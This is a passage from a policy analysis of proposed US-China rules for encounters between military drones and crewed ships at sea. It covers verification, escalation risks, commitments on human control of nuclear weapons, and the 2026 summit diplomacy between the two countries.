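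Other attempts to widen these rules have gone less well. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised to develop similar norms for coast guards. The Fletcher Security Review pointed out that none existed six years later, even though CUES could have served as a model. Singapore has promoted an underwater version of CUES, an effort Parameswaran follows in *Where Is Singapore's New Underwater Naval Protocol?* An underwater code would matter for drones like the one China seized, because a code for surface encounters is little help with a vehicle that nobody can see or call by radio.

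The "better rules" are also behind schedule. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned to have voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in effect in 2025 and a mandatory version in 2028. By mid-2025 it was aiming to adopt the voluntary code in May 2026 and bring the mandatory one into force in 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so navies would have to choose to follow it. American shipping law still generally requires or presumes a crew aboard, according to the GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit office. A U.S.–China amendment that relied on the IMO would have little to draw on for several years, so it would be safer to write the essential rules into the amendment itself.

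### The fuller agreement

Shugart's most ambitious route is a further agreement with several new provisions:

- Crewed ships and aircraft would get working radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed ones, where feasible.
- Neither side would blind the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or interfere with its control links.
- Uncrewed aircraft would fly in ways that minimise the danger to other aircraft.
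- Each side would have a way to announce that it had lost control of a vehicle.
- The two sides would define types of area where uncrewed vehicles must be unarmed. Either could announce such an area during a crisis, since they are unlikely to agree on permanent ones.
- Neither side would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines.
- Either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from all of this for as long as it needed to, except for the nuclear ban.

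The loss-of-control signal would be most useful to a captain facing a drone that is behaving strangely, because it would offer an explanation other than hostility. The COLREGs already include a similar signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre, which shows two red lights, one above the other. A drone can detect and broadcast that its radio link has failed, but it may not detect that its software has misread the situation. Its owner would then have to notice the problem and warn the other side, which requires a working line between the two militaries. A navy might also be slow to admit that an expensive drone was adrift when a rival could pick it up, or might falsely report a loss of control to disown a deliberate provocation.

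Shugart argues that rivals who distrust each other should regulate things they can check, because otherwise suspicion will undermine the agreement even when both sides comply. He sorts the possibilities roughly as follows.

| Another navy can check | Another navy cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude of the vehicles it can see | How many vehicles are in the area |
| Markings and lights | Whether software or a remote operator is in control |
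| Radio warnings and broadcast positions, by comparing them with its own sensors | Which state owns a vehicle, and whether a contractor is operating it |
| Whether vehicles follow the rules in routine encounters | What a vehicle will do if someone attacks it or comes too close |
| Weapons on some vehicles, by looking | Whether a vehicle carries nuclear weapons |
| | How a government will react to losing one |

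Most of his provisions concern the left-hand column. The exception is the ban on nuclear weapons, which is also the only provision that neither side could suspend. Another problem, according to an expert Shugart interviewed, is that the Pentagon's policy is not to discuss whether a particular ship, submarine or aircraft has nuclear weapons aboard. The ban might still be worth having as a public promise, because a lost or captured drone would be far more dangerous with a nuclear warhead. But each side would have to trust the other to keep that promise, and the rest of the plan tries to avoid relying on trust.

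Reporting could make up for some of what navies cannot observe. In *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025) propose that governments report uncrewed maritime systems to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. These reports would give a rival some idea of which systems a navy had acquired, but not which ones it had recently sent to the South China Sea.

Ownership may be the most awkward item on the right. The U.S. Navy has hired a company's Saildrone vessels for use in the Persian Gulf, and a foreign captain may not be able to tell one from a civilian research vessel. Baker (2025) expects cheap vehicles with both civilian and military uses to suit "gray zone" coercion, which stays short of open conflict. She hypothesizes that they will fit badly with maritime law and that the friction may lead to unpredictable escalation. An agreement between two defence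 ministries would do little about a drone that neither admitted to owning.

### The tabletop exercise

Shugart tried out his draft at the 2023 CNAS workshop, in an exercise run by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. In the scenario, China is holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands in 2030. The United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines, and both sides deploy large numbers of air and sea drones. The participants included current and former U.S. officials, serving and retired senior officers, diplomats, academics and people from AI companies.

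They concluded, according to Breaking Defense, that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused them or accepted and then broke them. The outlet's reporter compares this to driving carefully, which reduces a driver's accidents even when others on the road are reckless. In War on the Rocks, Shugart writes that the exercises also suggested CBMs may not work in a full-blown crisis.

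The exercise is a useful test of the draft but weak evidence about how a real crisis would go. The groups that played with different CBMs also had different members, so a calmer outcome in one group might have been due to its members. The case for acting alone depends most on how Chinese commanders would respond to an American declaration, which an exercise in Washington cannot show. The discouraging finding is perhaps the more credible of the two, since the exercise's organisers had no obvious reason to want it.

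### Drones as a "half-rung"

CBMs might fail in a crisis because governments could find it useful to attack each other's drones. Strategists often describe escalation as a ladder of increasingly violent steps. Shugart suggests that destroying an uncrewed vehicle is a "half-rung" on it, more forceful than a protest or a close pass but less forceful than killing someone. A government could show resolve by shooting down a drone, and its rival could accept the loss without much public pressure to retaliate.

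Iran's destruction of an American Global Hawk in June 2019 fits this well. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying it would have killed about 150 people and was disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The United States did not use force over the Reaper in 2023 either. *Looking back to look forward* also argues from past conflicts that the most revolutionary effect of autonomous systems may be to lower the economic and political costs of fighting, which helps states manage the risk of escalation.

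The same restraint makes attacks on drones more tempting. Shugart calls this a stability-instability paradox, in which clashes, even violent ones, may become more common because each is less likely to lead to war. The restraint also depends on both governments agreeing that a drone is worth little, and they may not agree. *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty* (2024), an article in the *Naval War College Review*, finds that operators and adversaries are still working out how to regard uncrewed vessels.

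The timing of a shootdown could matter more than the drone's price. Shugart argues that in a missile war at sea, the side that lands the first effective strike is likely to win, and that Chinese doctrine emphasises sudden attack. If China shot down drones watching its missile forces, American commanders might think such an attack had begun, even if Beijing meant only to send a message.

Shugart's rules are therefore in tension with his half-rung. Protecting drones from jamming and ramming makes accidents less likely in normal times, but in a crisis the rules would forbid the limited attacks that might let a government show resolve without killing anyone. His exemption clause lets both sides drop the rules then. Announcing the exemption before acting on it could also give a rival some warning, but the rival could read the announcement as preparation for an attack. A notice period might reduce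 that risk, but a government that wanted to act quickly would have little reason to respect it.

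## The 2023 CNAS report and the leaders' statements on human control

Shugart's plan applies once a drone and a ship are close to each other. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), published eight months earlier by Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene, covered military AI as a whole. It recommended negotiating confidence-building measures with Beijing while holding back China's military AI. Since then, the two countries' presidents have mostly made general statements about human control, and their militaries discuss ship and aircraft safety in separate meetings.

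### Five pathways to conflict

The 2023 report describes five "pathways" by which military AI could raise the risk of armed conflict or nuclear threats between the two countries. Stokes explained the risks more fully to a congressional commission on China, in testimony partly adapted from the report (Stokes 2024, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*). An encounter agreement would help with some of these risks much more than others.

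| Pathway | How it could lead to conflict | What an encounter agreement could do |
|---|---|---|
| Military balance | Many small gains, in maintenance and training as well as combat, add up to a Chinese advantage | Nothing |
| Decision-making and information | Leaders have less time to decide, or act on bad information from software | Give officers a way to check reports of an incident |
| Uncrewed autonomous systems | Leaders take more risks with drones, a rival finds a drone's action provocative, or a drone malfunctions | Set rules for how drones move and signal |
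| Surveillance | AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data, and new tools such as balloons operate where few norms exist | Limit how close a surveillance drone comes, but not what it learns |
| Command and communications | Attacks on command networks put leaders under pressure to use their weapons before they lose them | Protect drones' control links, if the parties ban jamming |

Only the third pathway is mainly about encounters, and Stokes thinks the first is perhaps the most likely source of danger. On his account, an encounter agreement deals with one of the lesser risks. That risk is also one of the few that two rivals could reduce together, since neither will agree to maintain its equipment less efficiently.

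The first pathway reflects an American point of view. Stokes worries that the risk of war could rise if AI tips the military balance towards Beijing. A Chinese analyst could make the same argument about American gains, and Stokes attributes some concerns of this kind to Chinese experts. They fear that American AI could find China's mobile missiles and submarines, and that uncrewed systems could help destroy them. He suggests that such fears may be one of several reasons China is expanding its nuclear arsenal.

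The evidence for all five pathways was thin in early 2024. Stokes called his list provisional and found little public information about AI systems that the PLA had fielded. At the time, China's lethal weapons did not appear to have any meaningful AI-based autonomy. He cited a test of AI for aiming artillery and the FH-97A, a drone under development to fly alongside crewed aircraft, but no crisis that AI had caused.

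### Restricting China's AI while negotiating

The 2023 report's first recommendation is to constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, but with measures narrow enough to avoid "self-defeating steps". Its other recommendations are to build up American military AI, negotiate CBMs on military AI with China, and keep pursuing general crisis-management arrangements. In his testimony, Stokes approved of the restrictions Washington had placed on chips and investment, and of its sanctions on companies linked to the PLA. He wanted the government to keep updating these measures as China found ways round them.

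The two halves of this policy conflict, because Washington would be asking Beijing for information about the same weapons it was trying to slow down. A Chinese official might suspect that honest answers would help the United States choose what to restrict next. But the combination is possible, since the United States signed INCSEA while it was limiting technology exports to the Soviet Union. Restrictions are probably easier to combine with encounter rules than with talks about software, because a navy can follow a rule on safe distances without revealing how its drones work.

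On a Monday in November 2026, three days before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xi still attended the meeting, and the two countries' militaries held safety talks in Shanghai the same week. China therefore did not make ending the restrictions a condition of talks, though it may still make this a condition of signing any agreement.

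Stokes proposed three early topics for talks on military AI, and advised keeping expectations modest:

- ranking military uses of AI by how risky they are
- exchanging selected information about how each side tests its systems
- working out how to keep humans involved in all actions related to nuclear weapons.

None of these is an encounter rule. The ranking would make no immediate difference to a captain watching an unfamiliar drone approach. Information about testing might help him a little. If his navy knew that China tested such drones with satellite navigation jammed, he would have less reason to expect the drone to behave erratically near a jammer.

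Stokes came closer to discussing encounters in the May 2026 article for CNAS in which he and Remler urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi. They wanted to extend the talks from nuclear to conventional weapons, and gave two examples of events that might require new rules: an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target, and a collision between the two countries' autonomous drone ships. They did not draft a rule for either, but thought talks could help each side distinguish accidents from deliberate acts.

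The collision shows how hard that could be. With nobody aboard either ship, the main evidence would be the ships' own logs, and neither government would have much reason to believe the other's. Rules on who should give way would help assign blame only if both sides accepted the same account of what happened. An agreement could deal with this by specifying which data each ship must record and when its owner must share them. Navies would be reluctant to hand over full sensor records, but a log of position, speed and course would reveal much less.

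### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reaching this commitment took a year of what Stokes and Remler call "grinding diplomacy." The commitment was political and did not provide for inspections or require either country to give up a weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre had included human control of nuclear launch among the measures in their 2021 report for CNAS. Their argument rests partly on the shortage of data on rare events, the extreme case being a nuclear attack. Warning systems without AI have produced false alarms, and people tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias).

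The promise of human control also doesn't protect against automation bias. If a president ordered a launch because faulty software showed incoming missiles, the government would still have kept its promise, because a human made the decision. Stokes warned in testimony that AI could leave leaders with less time and worse information, and requiring a human to make the final decision solves neither problem.

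The "dead hand" objection is that human control could weaken deterrence. A government that fears that a surprise attack could kill its leaders may want a system that can retaliate without them. Such a government may see promising human control as close to promising not to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, although officers in a bunker reportedly still had a part in the launch. The objection should matter more to China than to the United States, because China's arsenal is smaller and Chinese experts already worry about how well it would survive an attack.

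Xi made the commitment anyway, perhaps because it matched what the Communist Party already wanted. Stokes notes that Chinese leaders insist on tight political control, particularly of nuclear weapons, and he expected them to hesitate before using AI for strategic decisions. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* analyses writings by Chinese experts, many of whom were uneasy about using AI they could not trust in military settings. But Stokes also says that Chinese leaders might come to trust programmable machines more than their own officers.

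The commitment may not rule out a "dead hand", a system that would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack disabled a country's leadership. Leaders who switched on such a system during a crisis could say they had made the decision to use nuclear weapons themselves, in advance. Stokes and Remler want lower-level experts to settle what human control means in practice, and whether it permits a dead hand would be one of the harder questions for them.

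Such a commitment serves a different purpose from an encounter rule. If an autonomous Chinese boat rammed a U.S. destroyer in the South China Sea, both governments would still have kept the 2024 commitment, because nobody would have considered using a nuclear weapon. The commitment would matter only if the collision led to fighting and the fighting to a nuclear crisis. An encounter rule would apply in the minutes before the collision and would require the boat's programmers to make it keep clear of the destroyer.

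The two also differ in what other countries can see. Sailors on the destroyer can film the boat's course, but no foreign navy can watch China's leaders decide whether to launch a missile. Encounters also happen often enough for each side to build a record of how the other behaves, which nobody should want for nuclear decisions.

### The Washington and Shenzhen summits

The two governments made little progress on the subject after the 2024 statement. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but according to Stokes and Remler, the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by May 2026.

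That changed when Xi visited Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. It also promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

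The quoted wording neither includes nor excludes military systems, but there are two reasons to suspect that the channel is mainly for civilian AI. First, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than the Pentagon, worked on it in the talks before the summit. Second, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry listed a separate military agreement, under which the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

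This division could complicate the response to a drone accident. If faulty software sent an American drone into a Chinese ship, the case might belong to the AI channel because of the software, to the military's crisis channel because it could lead to shooting, or to the MMCA because it was a collision at sea. Under INCSEA, a navy knew to send its complaint through the naval attaché. The United States and China would benefit from agreeing in advance which office would handle such a case.

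Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described a more ambitious understanding to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he put it both broadly and narrowly. The broad version is that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". The narrow version is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

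The difference matters at sea. A patrol drone's change of course is a military decision but hardly a major one, so only the broad version would cover an ordinary encounter. Taken literally, though, the broad version would rule out any drone that keeps working after it loses its radio link, and neither military is likely to accept that. The narrow version is more plausible, but it would not cover a drone that comes too close.

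Even the narrow version does not specify what counts as involvement. An officer might approve each attack, supervise the system with the power to stop it, or only write its orders before it leaves port. Counting the last as involvement would permit almost any autonomous weapon.

The Chinese account does not confirm either version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. The Chinese-language report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation, but it also does not mention military uses of AI.

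In the official accounts of the summit, China has not committed itself to what Bessent described. Such accounts leave a lot out, so the leaders may well have agreed on something like it. But an American officer who accused a Chinese counterpart of breaking the understanding could cite only a television interview.

### Talks between the two militaries

As the leaders met in Shenzhen, officers from both countries held the annual MMCA session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They discussed air and maritime security and reviewed how the two sides had carried out the 2014 memorandum over the past year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The Chinese navy said they also agreed on the agenda for the working group's 2027 meetings, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement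 working group meeting* (2026).

Neither account mentions AI or uncrewed systems. The two Chinese reports on Shenzhen and the quoted passages of the September fact sheet do not mention uncrewed ships or aircraft either. The officers in Shanghai could have discussed drones without announcing it, as INCSEA's reviews also relied on discretion. An amendment like Shugart's would fit naturally on the 2027 agenda, but the Chinese statements do not list the agenda's topics.

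The two militaries have been slow to agree on the crisis-communication memorandum. Their working group discussed it at the group's fourth meeting, in Washington on 2 and 3 November. In mid-November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the Trump administration were delaying the negotiations, although the two sides were trying to reach agreement before the Shenzhen meeting. Xinhua's report on that meeting does not mention a signing.

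CSIS disclosed that the Chinese military had twice refused to discuss military AI with the Pentagon. Relations have still improved since then, but it is less clear that the PLA has changed its mind. The public commitments on AI have come from Xi and from civilian ministries, while the published accounts of the military meetings cover ships, aircraft and crisis communication. According to the statements on the Shanghai session, its purpose was to carry out the consensus between the two presidents. If that description is accurate, the surest way to get drones onto the MMCA agenda would be for Xi and Trump to agree to add them.

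### Chinese arguments for and against encounter rules

Encounter rules have had Chinese supporters. Zhou, the PLA officer who welcomed the 2014 memorandum, considered it a good beginning that was only half finished. After the Shanghai session, a Chinese military expert made the usual case for such talks in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), saying that regular dialogue makes miscalculation less likely and that good emergency channels can stop an unexpected incident from escalating. An essay on China-US Focus argues that the two countries, as major AI and military powers, should share responsibility for the risks of military AI.

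China also has a good reason to refuse. Many of the encounters take place near its coast, where American ships and aircraft go to watch Chinese forces. Rules that make those missions safer also make them easier to continue. If China harasses the missions to discourage them, as the National Defense University study argues, accepting the rules would mean giving up a useful form of pressure in exchange for safer conditions for patrols it does not want at all.

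Drones could strengthen this objection. If they are Shugart's "half-rung", China can harass uncrewed patrols more roughly than crewed ones and at less risk, and his amendments would remove that option.

But China increasingly has drones of its own to protect. Stokes calls it the world's largest exporter of military drones and cites a Pentagon finding that the PLA wants more autonomy in its aerial, surface and underwater vehicles. The more of these craft China sends near American and allied ships, the more it stands to gain from a ban on ramming and jamming. INCSEA had a similar symmetry, since each navy harassed the other and had ships at risk.

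American and Chinese officials also disagree about whether trust or openness comes first. American officials tend to treat transparency and verification as ways to build trust, whereas Chinese officials have often argued that trust has to exist before a country can be open about its forces. The Chinese position is partly self-serving, because secrecy hides weaknesses as well as strengths, but it is also a reasonable response to the security dilemma that Xiao describes.

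Stokes's suggestion of exchanging information about testing faces this problem. Encounter rules avoid part of it because they cover visible behaviour, but they would not settle what the drones are for. If Beijing believes that Washington wants the rules so that it can watch China's coast more safely, an American drone that follows them will only confirm that suspicion.
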